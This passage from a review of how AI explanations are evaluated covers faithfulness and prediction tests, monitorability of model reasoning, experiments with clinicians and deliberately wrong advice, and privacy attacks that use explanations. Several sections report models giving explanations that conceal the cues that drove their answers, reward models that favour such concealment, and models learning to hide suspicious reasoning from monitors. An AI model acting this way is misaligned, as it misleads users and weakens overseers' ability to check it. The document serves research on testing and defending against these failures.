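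Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing cue doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false. But a user normally gets one explanation, not 16. If a loan applicant's postcode changed the decision, a letter explaining the decision without mentioning the postcode is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

Cue tests may also underestimate how faithful a model's written reasoning is on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can copy a professor's answer without any reasoning, so its score on such questions may be a poor guide to how faithful its reasoning is in a long calculation.

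### Predicting the model's behaviour

A good explanation should help people to predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) works like this:

1. Record the model's answer to a question and its explanation.
2. Write a variant of the question.
3. Show a predictor the original question and answer, and ask how the model will answer the variant.
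4. Add the explanation and ask the predictor again.
5. Run the model on the variant and check both predictions.

The predictor can be a person or another language model. If it predicts the model's answer correctly on 70 of 100 variants without the explanations and on 78 with them, the explanations raise its accuracy by 8 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that a gain near zero may only mean the model was easy to predict without them. A negative gain means the explanations misled the predictor.

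The results so far conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that leading models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predictors across seven domains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two models helped none of five predictors. Training the models to explain themselves didn't consistently help, because their confident, specific claims about what would change their answers were often wrong. The second study looked at mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended requests, whereas earlier work with better results had models explain how they classified rows of a table. Safety investigators most need explanations of mistakes and odd behaviour, so the negative result deserves more weight in safety investigations.

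### A benchmark built on a game

Step 3 is important because a predictor may already know the subject. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, where language models explained the decisions of separate, simpler models, including classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. A language model that never consulted these three classifiers scored 0.74 for faithfulness, where chance was 0.5, and beat every method that did consult them.

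Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, such as blood glucose for diabetes. The same language model's average score fell to 0.60. Its score dropped from 0.78 to 0.44 on reoffending but rose on diabetes. The language model had probably been describing how such classifiers usually behave.

Kim and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, published in May 2026, on Crafter, a game where general knowledge helps less. A player explores, gathers materials and makes tools. The researchers trained one program to seek diamonds, another to hoard items and a third to avoid attacking monsters. Two of these programs can take the same action in the same situation for different reasons.

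The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a program, a game situation and a question such as "When will the model sleep?" Ten of the questions are about why the program did something, 11 about what it would do if something changed, 10 about what would change its action, and 10 about its plans. A language model derives five predictions from each explanation, each pairing a change to the situation with the action that should follow. The researchers then make each change and run the program. Faithfulness is the share of correct predictions, averaged over three attempts at each scenario.

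| Method of explanation | Why | What if | What would change it | Plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Language model using tools in planned steps | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
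| Planned steps, then rereading the draft | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Planned steps, then testing each claim | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The language model that used tools freely scored only 0.08 on "why" questions, or about 12 correct predictions out of 150. Yet a language model rated the same explanations 0.90 for informativeness, 1.00 for relevance and 0.99 for fluency. The raw tool output averaged 0.26 for fluency, but it was more faithful on "why" questions than every method except the method that tested its claims.

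That method, which Kim and colleagues call FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the program. Suppose one claim is that the program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the situation and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without such tests made almost no difference. When Kim and colleagues scored both approaches on identical drafts, FAX did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

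FAX has a built-in advantage because it checks claims with the same kind of intervention that the benchmark uses for scoring. The predictions come from the explanation, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests. No people took part, and all the language models came from one family. FAX used 38,700 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 6,000 for free use of tools.

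A score of 0.46 still means that most predictions were wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that users who see the word "verified" may relax their oversight, and that in a hospital or court this could do more harm than an openly uncertain explanation.

### Visible reasoning in late 2026

Cue test results may go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening in the models it tests before release. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

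In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models can control what their written reasoning shows. The researchers consider these measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers should therefore repeat explanation tests on each new model instead of relying on its predecessor's score.

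### Rewarding explanations that readers like

Developers often train language models on human preferences, usually with a reward model that stands in for human judges. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that both the reward model and human judges see only the text of an answer, not how the model reached it. The researchers gave a model a useful cue that it was not supposed to use. On average, the reward model scored responses higher when they didn't admit using the cue. Training on those scores would favour concealment, and users might like the resulting explanations more but learn less from them.

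If a developer penalises reasoning that looks suspicious, the model may learn to hide the evidence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that instead rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The method needs no monitor to judge the reasoning, and it made monitoring easier for three models whose reasoning had become less useful through earlier training. But a false reason can also predict an answer well, as the invented request for a haiku about antibiotics did, so developers would still need to run cue tests after such training.

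### Personal data in the reasoning

Showing more of the reasoning gives testers more to check, but it can also expose personal data that the model was given. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models acting as personal assistants and found that their reasoning often contained sensitive user data. Attackers could extract the data with planted instructions, and the models sometimes included it in their answers by accident. When the models reasoned for longer, their final answers became more cautious, but their reasoning revealed more sensitive data.

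*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same problem with confidential records about other people. Depending on the model, 3–49% of replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning in a small Qwen model cut the share of answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. Someone who tested only the answers would have concluded that privacy had improved. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning didn't significantly help.

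In *Loose Lips* (2026), AI agents talked to each other, and the agents that completed more of their task also tended to leak more private data. Reasoning versions of the Qwen models generally leaked more than the ordinary versions, though reasoning alone didn't explain the difference.

The people in the records usually have no say in whether a tester reads or stores the reasoning. Testers can avoid most of this risk by running cue tests on invented records. If an investigation needs real records, the developer can give a few auditors the full reasoning under confidentiality rules and show users a summary. The auditors should then test the summary too, because it may leave out an influence they found in the full text.

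## Testing explanations on people

An explanation can accurately reflect a model and still not help the person reading it. A doctor might misread a heatmap, or find it so reassuring that they stop thinking through the case themselves. Faithfulness scores don't measure either problem, so researchers also run experiments in which people make decisions with and without explanations.

Researchers who test explanations on people have to decide who takes part, how closely the task resembles real work, and whether to record opinions or decisions. They also have to decide how much of the AI's advice will be wrong, which can reverse the result. Giving wrong advice also creates an ethical problem, because the experiment works only if participants don't know which advice is wrong.

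### Who takes part and what they do

The most informative participants are the people who would use the system at work, but they are busy and expensive to recruit. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI systems for medical images. About two-thirds of the studies had 10 clinicians or fewer. The review counts 861 clinicians, but that figure includes the 118 mostly lay participants in Mertes and colleagues' pneumonia experiment.

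Members of the public are much easier to find, but they may not read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, paid online participants to predict which university students would drop out. In one explanation they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who received it failed to follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation, so an experimenter who assumed that everyone had read the explanations would have misunderstood the results. Carelessness does not fully explain this, because in the case with the hidden instruction the AI agreed with the answer participants had already chosen, which gave them little reason to read on. Their accuracy also rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterwards.

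Simplifying a task can also change what it measures. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied people who check factual claims with the help of an AI system. In trial sessions, volunteers often read the source documents and ignored the AI, because the documents were enough to settle the question. The researchers then set a five-minute limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, instead of whether each claim was true. The 208 participants in the main experiment still overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source. The new task was better for studying how people judge AI advice, but it could no longer show how often they would consult that advice at all.

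Asking people for their opinion of an explanation is easier than measuring how it affects their decisions, and usually gives more favorable results. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured trust found that explanations increased it, and 20 of the 22 that measured clinical usefulness had positive results. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by deliberately including wrong predictions. Two of them found that explanations improved safety, and both had designed their explanations to make doctors question the AI. Another two found harm. In one of those, clinicians went along with the AI on 86% of the cases it had misclassified, a problem that a hospital relying on satisfaction surveys would have missed.

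### Why some of the advice has to be wrong

An experiment in which the AI system is always right can show that explanations persuade people to accept good advice, but it can't measure overreliance, because participants do best by always agreeing with the system. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, used only correct advice to keep the experiment short, and lists this as a limitation.

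To study overreliance, researchers need to show people some wrong advice. Using a model's natural mistakes is realistic, but a model that is right 95% of the time makes only about one mistake in 20 cases, which is too few to study. Researchers can instead pick cases so that a fixed share of the advice is wrong, train a model to be biased, or write the advice themselves. These methods produce more data, but the mistakes may be unlike those of a real system.

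Whichever method they choose, researchers have to keep something from the participants, and some keep back a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, but they do show how strongly a run of good advice can lead people to accept bad advice.

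### When the AI's diagnosis is wrong

One hope is that explanations will expose a model's bad reasons. A University of Michigan team tested this in an experiment that the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. The university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible for real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

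Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points on their own and by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore recovered 2.3 of the lost points (figures are rounded), a difference that was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't restore all the lost accuracy.

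The heatmaps for the biased models did highlight irrelevant features. When a model relied on age, its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But for the heatmap to help, a clinician had to notice this, work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and discard the model's advice.

Written reasoning seems easier to check, since it consists of medical claims that a doctor can compare with the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases with scans and asked them to type a diagnosis for each. One group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or step-by-step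 reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers kept the model's mistakes in the output.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those given lists, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors.

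The figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support that conclusion. When the first diagnosis on a list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63–80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. They adopted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25.0–30.6% of the time when it came with almost no explanation, so the reasoning protected them no better. These rates come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per group.

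Part of the 12.2-point gain came from better advice. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was either right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison left out the cases where the format changed whether the model was right, and another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The experiment is good evidence against using lists from a model that often makes mistakes, but weaker evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

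### When the explanation is wrong

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the ten factors that most influenced each dose. In the main part of the study, eight clinicians, four of whom had only one to three years of experience, set doses for 40 cases. Their average error, measured against the dose that a panel of specialists chose, was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The further drop in error from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, but average confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

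The researchers then made faulty explanations for ten cases by shuffling the factors and their effects. Specialists checked that none of the claims was medically plausible. The clinicians still saw the system's real dose recommendation, and nobody told them the explanation was faulty. The earlier benefits weakened and in some cases reversed, and the junior doctors were affected worst.

The experiment was small, and the clinicians received the different kinds of help in a fixed order. He and colleagues also measured benefit with a score that combines dose accuracy with confidence, so the result can't be converted into units of insulin. A drop in confidence would have been a sensible response to a nonsensical explanation. Still, the experiment gives hospitals a reason to test explanations separately from advice, especially if junior staff will use them.

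The radiology experiment suggests that readers can overlook bad reasoning. When the model's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw step-by-step output followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. The two figures come from different cases, so the reasoning may not explain the difference, but there is no sign that errors in it made radiologists less likely to follow the diagnosis.

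### How the share of wrong advice changes the result

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used an everyday task, which let the researchers recruit more people and control the AI's errors. 240 people with experience of used cars each judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. An AI system had judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. All participants saw the combined judgement. Some also saw the separate judgements, and some saw written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined judgement was right 75% of the time.

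Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference. Explanations therefore made people somewhat more accurate overall but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

Because every decision had only two options, a participant was right only by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. Overall accuracy is therefore:

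accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × R

where p is the share of advice that is correct, F is how often people follow correct advice, and R is how often they reject wrong advice. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy without explanations is 0.8 × 69.9% + 0.2 × 40.0% = 63.9%. The table gives the results for explanations and for the separate judgements, which raised F from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered R from 41.9% to 35.8%.

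| Share of advice that is right | Without explanations | With explanations | Without separate judgements | With separate judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.9% | 67.2% | 64.2% | 66.9% |
| 75% (as tested) | 62.4% | 65.4% | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| 20% | 46.0% | 45.1% | 47.5% | 43.6% |

The same behaviour looks like an improvement when the AI is usually right and like a harm when it is usually wrong. Explanations help only when the AI is right more than about 33% of the time, and the separate judgements help only when it is right more than about 55% of the time. The 33% figure is uncertain because it depends on the small, non-significant drop in R. Reports on such experiments should therefore give F and R as well as overall accuracy, so that readers can work out the result for their own system.

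The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a much worse AI, but they might not if they could see it failing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for particular answers to reasoning questions. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not learn to distrust the bad assistant. Many people who use AI for advice on careers or investments never get feedback this quickly.

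Unexpectedly, participants rejected wrong advice less often when they could see that the judgement from the photographs agreed with the one from the specifications (25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%). Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. The researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right; it was right 75% of the time either way. Both judgements also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

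### Why the experiments disagree

The main results differ partly because the experiments make different comparisons. The 12.2-point gain for radiologists is relative to having no AI, so it includes the value of the advice. The 2.3-point recovery in the Michigan experiment is the effect of adding heatmaps to advice that clinicians already had. The second kind of comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to add explanations to an existing system.

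The studies also involved different kinds of mistakes. The Michigan team built models with a systematic bias, the radiologists faced whatever errors GPT-4 made, and in the insulin experiment only the explanation was faulty. A doctor who is good at rejecting an odd diagnosis may still not notice when the reasons given for a sensible dose are wrong.

Explanations probably also help more when readers can check them. Mishra and colleagues note that their explanations described how the system reached its advice, but gave participants no further evidence about the car. By contrast, a radiologist can check a statement such as "there is fluid around the left lung" against the scan. This may be why step-by-step reasoning did better than lists, though Spitzer and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

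Even so, the experiments agree more than their main results suggest. Heatmaps, step-by-step reasoning and written explanations of car prices were all associated with better decisions when the AI was mostly right. None of them clearly improved people's ability to reject wrong advice compared with the same kind of advice with little or no explanation. Developers shouldn't rely on explanations to guard against their system's mistakes unless they have measured R for that system and its users.

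### A fraud experiment with a more realistic task

An experiment with real experts and real data can still give the wrong answer if the task is too simple. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to review online purchases, and found that explanations made them significantly more accurate. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, company and kinds of explanation, but made the task more like the analysts' job.

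Half of the purchases in the first experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the second, which is the real rate among purchases the company sends to its analysts. In the second experiment, the analysts could also pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers tested 500 purchases in each condition and added two conditions with fake explanations. One showed random features of the purchase, and the other showed useless details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

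They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. With their settings, approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a $300 loss, because of the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a genuine $100 order counts as an $80 loss. Accuracy treats the two mistakes equally. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every purchase would be 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts scored in any condition.

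The benefit of explanations disappeared. Showing analysts only the model's risk score cut their average decision time from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds. Adding explanations raised it to between 57.7 and 67.3 seconds, depending on the method, without significantly reducing lost revenue. Analysts made about equally good decisions with random explanations as with real ones, but they said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often when they had real explanations.

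Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change removed the benefit. They also tested only three analysts, though no one else at the company did this job. Still, a company that had relied on the first experiment would have paid for explanations that slowed its staff down and made them overconfident. Overconfident analysts could also have harmed customers by blocking genuine orders.

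### Ethics review and consent

Researchers who experiment on people normally need the participants' consent and approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. Spitzer and colleagues had both for their experiment with radiologists, as did Mishra and colleagues for theirs with used-car buyers. The insulin study had approval to use patients' records, and the hospitals' committees waived the requirement for patients' consent because the data were old and could not be traced to them. The article describes neither consent nor debriefing for the eight clinicians, who received faulty explanations.

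Professionals who take part in these tests are research subjects too, which is easy to overlook because they seem to be there to help with the evaluation. When a doctor follows bad advice in an experiment, the mistake is recorded. The insulin study plots each clinician's dosing errors under a code, but with only eight participants, colleagues may be able to guess who is who. A junior doctor may also find it hard to refuse to take part if a supervisor is running the study. Researchers can reduce these risks by having someone outside the department recruit participants, publishing only group results when the group is small, and promising in the consent form that employers won't see individual scores.

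Consent doesn't always cover everything researchers want to study. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2025, 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman, and then received AI advice. The consent process explained that the study was about the advice but left out its second aim, which was to test whether the patient's race and sex affected the doctors' decisions. A doctor might reasonably have wanted to know that the study was testing for racial bias.

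### For and against concealing wrong advice

The argument for concealment is that a warning changes the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. Clinicians aren't told in advance that a recommendation will be wrong. If participants know they are being tested for overreliance, they will look for errors, and the system will seem safer than it is. Patients would then be harmed. There is evidence that such information affects behaviour. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) reports that participants became more accurate overall when told about the kinds of case in which an AI system tended to fail, mainly because they relied on the AI more in other cases. They didn't consistently correct the failures they had been warned about.

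The same result can support the argument against concealment. If describing a system's weaknesses helps people use it, a responsible hospital would describe them to its staff. An experiment that hides the weaknesses then measures a situation that shouldn't arise. Concealment also undermines consent, because people can't agree to a risk they don't know about. Doctors who feel tricked may refuse to join later studies or stop trusting real AI advice that could help their patients.

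Full concealment may also be unnecessary. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the consent form said that the study required some deception and promised a full explanation at the end, and the instructions said that the advisor might not always be correct. Yet in the first experiment, the language model persuaded participants to accept its answer in 79% of the final conversations, so a general warning can still leave plenty of overreliance to measure. Doctors might respond differently to the same warning, because most participants in that experiment were psychology students and the final question was one they had felt unsure about.

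Researchers should therefore normally warn participants that some advice or explanations may be wrong, without saying which or how many, and ask them to agree to this in advance. A team that wants to hide the possibility of errors, or to build false confidence as in the mammogram experiment, should have to show the ethics committee why such a warning would spoil the result. A small pilot with a harmless task could help show whether it would.

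### Participants who leave with false beliefs

Bad explanations can affect people after the experiment ends. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes earlier work in which participants identified architectural styles with the help of an AI system. Those who received incorrect explanations did worse both with the AI and afterwards on their own. They had presumably learned false rules about what the styles look like.

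*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that deceptive explanations convinced people more than honest ones did, and could strengthen belief in misinformation. In the study, 1,199 participants judged whether statements and headlines were true, then saw an AI system's feedback and could change their answers.

The usual remedy is debriefing, in which the researchers explain after the experiment what they concealed and why, and correct any false information. Jones and colleagues revealed that the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong. They also gave each participant a list of all the questions with the correct answers, and an address to write to with concerns. The list was important because participants' accuracy on the final question had been 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, so telling them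 only that some of the advice was wrong would have left them to guess which.

When the explanations are faulty, the debriefing should give the correct answers, identify the false reasons and state the right ones. This is most urgent for professionals. A Shanghai hospital had used the insulin system since December 2022, so a clinician who worked there could have applied a false idea from the experiment to a real patient, or lost trust in the system's genuine explanations. Researchers should debrief clinicians before their next shift, ask a few questions to check that the correction has worked, and send the same information to anyone who drops out early.

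Debriefing may not undo every effect, because even good advice can leave people worse off later. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested people's ability to recognise false news. Talking to an AI system improved their judgement by 21% at the time, but their unaided performance on new items later declined by 15.3%. Correcting the facts in a debriefing would not have fixed this, because participants had come to depend on the AI rather than to hold a false belief. Studies that last for weeks should test participants without AI at the start and the end, and offer training to those whose skills have declined.

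### Past cases and live care

All four medical and car-price experiments used either past cases or cases without a patient. With past cases, the researchers usually know the right answer, and a participant's mistake can't harm the patient. But participants also know that their mistakes can't harm the patient, so they may take less care than they would with a patient in front of them. They may also take more care, because no other patients are waiting.

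Invented cases also protect patients' privacy. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of breast imaging, used synthetic cases that experts had reviewed. It presents this as a safe way for hospitals to see how doctors work with an AI system before using it with patients. But the cases were written descriptions of scans, and a doctor who does well with a description might not do as well with the image.

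Live studies can produce quite different results from laboratory experiments. Among the eight studies that Ud Din and colleagues considered least prone to bias, only one tested explanations during real care. In that study, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with heatmaps as they worked. The model was highly accurate, but the doctors didn't change their diagnoses. A laboratory experiment might have found a benefit or overreliance that didn't occur in this emergency department.

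Researchers can't ethically plant wrong advice in live care, even if the participating doctors consent, because the patient would bear the risk. They should first use past or invented cases to measure how much doctors over-rely on the system. If the results are good enough to justify a live study, researchers can record how doctors respond to mistakes the system makes on its own, with a second clinician checking decisions before they affect treatment. Such a study also raises the question of consent from patients, who have more at stake than the doctors.

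## Testing what explanations reveal about private data

An accurate, useful explanation can still reveal private data. An explanation of why a bank's model rejected a loan application depends on the applicant's details and on the records of past customers used to train the model. An attacker may be able to use the explanation to infer private details about the applicant or those customers. Written reasoning can repeat personal data outright, but heatmaps, scores and counterfactuals leak it indirectly, so testers have to run attacks to find the leaks. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) compared 25 studies of such attacks and recommended how to test for them.

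### How explanations leak

Models usually behave differently on their training records than on new ones. Training makes a model confident about the records it learns from. This pushes the decision boundary, where the output switches from one answer to another, away from those records. A training record therefore tends to lie farther from the boundary than a new one.

Many feature attributions use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly. Far from the decision boundary, small changes make little difference, so all the scores are close to zero, while near it some scores are large. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) based an attack on this difference. They measured how widely each record's scores varied and guessed that records with little variation came from the training data. The attacker needs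 the explanation, but not the correct answer or the model's confidence.

A counterfactual explanation shows the distance to the boundary more directly. Suppose a bank tells one refused applicant that an extra $2,000 of income would have been enough, and tells another that it would have taken $15,000. The second applicant is farther from the boundary and so, other things being equal, more likely to be in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents attacks that need only one counterfactual per person. The pattern reversed when a generative model produced the counterfactuals, so that a short distance indicated a training record, probably because such models tend to generate examples close to their training data. An attacker has to know which pattern applies, and could find out by training similar models.

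Attribution scores can also reveal the input they describe. The model f = 2a + b + 3c, used earlier to compare baselines, gives scores of 6, 5 and 3 for one person when the baseline is zero. Anyone who knows the weights can divide the scores by 2, 1 and 3 to recover the person's values of 3, 5 and 1. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that such recovery is exact when the model is linear and the scores are exact Shapley values, a popular type of score that divides the output among the features. Commercial systems generally return approximate scores, and their models are often more complicated, so an attacker gets estimates of the person's values.

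Some explanations contain training records. One method explains a decision by listing the training examples that influenced it most. Shokri and colleagues applied it to a model trained on 2,000 hospital records. When each explanation listed five examples, 63% of the training patients appeared in the explanation of their own case. An attacker who already has a patient's record could submit it and, if the explanation listed it, would know it was in the training data.

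### Harm to people and harm to the model's owner

Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker already has the record. One of the datasets in these experiments consists entirely of people with diabetes, and the model predicts which of them will soon return to hospital. Learning that someone's record is in that training data therefore reveals that they have diabetes.

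Reconstruction attacks recover details the attacker did not have, even about people who are not in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits data for invented customers to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then obtains a real customer's explanation report and estimates that customer's data from it. The features that most influenced the model's output were the easiest to recover. Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received that information, because other features were correlated with it.

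A reconstruction score needs to be compared with the score an attacker could get by guessing. In the census data that Shokri and colleagues used, 86% of people are white, so an attacker who always guessed "white" would be right 86% of the time without seeing any explanation.

Copying a model mainly harms its owner. A gradient explanation of a linear model gives the attacker all the model's weights in one request. Milli and colleagues trained a copy of a small image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient explanations, but needed 1,000 requests when they received only labels. Counterfactuals also help attackers copy a model, because each one marks a point near the model's decision boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues used them to copy an income classifier with about 93% fidelity in 1,000 requests. Copying can also indirectly harm the people whose data trained the model, because an attacker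 can use the copy to prepare attacks on that data.

Testers should report these risks separately. A company might refuse to explain its decisions on privacy grounds when its real concern is that a competitor will copy the model, and readers could not tell the two risks apart from a single "leakage score".

### Setting up the test

Oksuz and colleagues criticise studies that describe the attacker only as "black-box", because the term covers systems ranging from those that return only a label to those that return full gradients. They recommend specifying who requests the explanation (the caller), whose record it describes (the data subject), and who the attacker is. One person may fill all three roles, but in Luo's attack a customer is both the caller and the data subject, and the attacker is someone else.

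The tester should also state how the attacker gets the explanation:

- The system returns it in response to the attacker's own request.
- The attacker works it out from the system's predictions, for instance by changing features and watching the output.
- The attacker steals, intercepts or finds a report that the system produced for another person.
- The attacker has inside access to the training process or the model.
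- The developer has published a simpler stand-in model that explains the whole system.

Switching off the explanation feature blocks only the first route.

A membership test then needs records whose status the tester knows, with members and non-members from the same source. If the members are patients of one hospital and the non-members patients of another, the attack may succeed by telling the hospitals apart. The tester runs the attack twice, first with the system's predictions alone and then with the explanations added, keeping everything else the same. The leak due to the explanation is:

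extra leakage = attack's score with the explanation − attack's score without it

Many studies skip this comparison. Liu and colleagues hid the parts of an image that an explanation ranked highest and tracked how the model's confidence fell. Their attack was much stronger than older ones, even when they chose the parts without an explanation. Much of the improvement came from querying the model many times about each image.

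Accuracy can also be a misleading score. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of training records with near certainty and guesses the rest. Its accuracy would be barely above 50%, yet the people it identified would have lost their privacy. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack correctly flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). They suggest a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.1% if there are enough records. With only 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means one wrongly flagged person.

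### What the attacks achieved

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested their stronger attack on three datasets and three methods for generating counterfactuals. They compared the distance for each person with the distances produced by similar models trained without that person's record. The table shows the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, where random guessing would also score 1%.

| Records | Gradient search | Random search | Generative model |
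|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 1.35% | 3.72% | 5.13% |
| Census income | 1.58% | 0.95% | 1.34% |
| Diabetes patients | 1.13% | 1.59% | No counterfactuals found |

The best result, 5.13%, is five times what guessing would achieve, but most of the others are close to chance. How a bank generates its counterfactuals can evidently matter as much as whether it provides them.

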